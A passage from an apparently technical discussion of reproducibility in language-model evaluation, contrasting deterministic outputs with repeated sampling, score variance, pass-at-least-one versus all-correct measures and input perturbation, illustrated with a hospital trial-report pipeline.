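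In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to repeatable outputs as a goal. They argue that a language model defines a range of possible outputs with different probabilities, and that a single fixed output hides this range. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means each possible output keeps the same probability. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same even if the words change. They consider the last two more important, because testing one fixed output per prompt can miss rare but dangerous responses.

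Suppose stage two has a 55% chance of producing the correct table for one trial report and a 45% chance of swapping the rows. If the software always picks the more likely table, the result is correct every time, and the hospital gets no warning that the swapped table was almost as likely. On a similar report with the odds reversed, the software would pick the wrong table every time.

Fixed outputs can also make test scores less precise. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a calculation in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. These are the values for a model whose chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With enough repeated runs at temperature 1, each question's average score approaches that chance, giving a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, chances above one half become scores of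 1 and those below it become 0, giving a variance of 1/4. The tester would then need three times as many questions for the same precision.

The hospital can avoid this problem by running stage two repeatedly, for example 20 times with seeds 1 to 20, and publishing all the results. In the example above, about nine of the 20 tables would be swapped. With deterministic software, another team could use the same seeds and get the same tables. The objection from Joshi and colleagues is a good reason not to rely on one output, but it doesn't justify rejecting deterministic software.

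An average over many runs can still be misleading. Suppose model A answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while model B answers every question correctly in half of the wordings. Both are right 50% of the time. If p is the share of wordings in which a model answers a question correctly, its chances over five randomly chosen wordings are:

at least one right = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

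all five right = p⁵

Averaged over the questions, model A scores 50% on both measures. Model B scores 96.9% on the first and 3.1% on the second. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. In 53% of the pairs, one model was better on the first measure and the other was better on the second. A hospital that uses the first summary it gets should care more about the second measure.

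Repeated runs of one prompt also miss some faults. If a different reading of the prompt turns up in 1% of runs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Richter and Papadakis estimate that running each of their 378 beginners' tasks that many times would cost over $391, compared with $1.30 for running each once. If the model always misreads the prompt in the same way, more runs won't reveal the fault.

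Researchers often learn more by changing the input than by repeating it. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends averaging over test items, wordings and repeated runs. More runs with the same model, temperature and scoring method do not reduce the effect of those choices, so researchers should also vary them or report how much the result depends on them.

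The most useful change to the falls pipeline would be to the passage that stage two receives. The hospital could put the treated patients first in "20 of 100 controls and 12 of 100 treated patients" and run the stage again. If the rows of the table change places, the model is following the order of the numbers instead of their labels.
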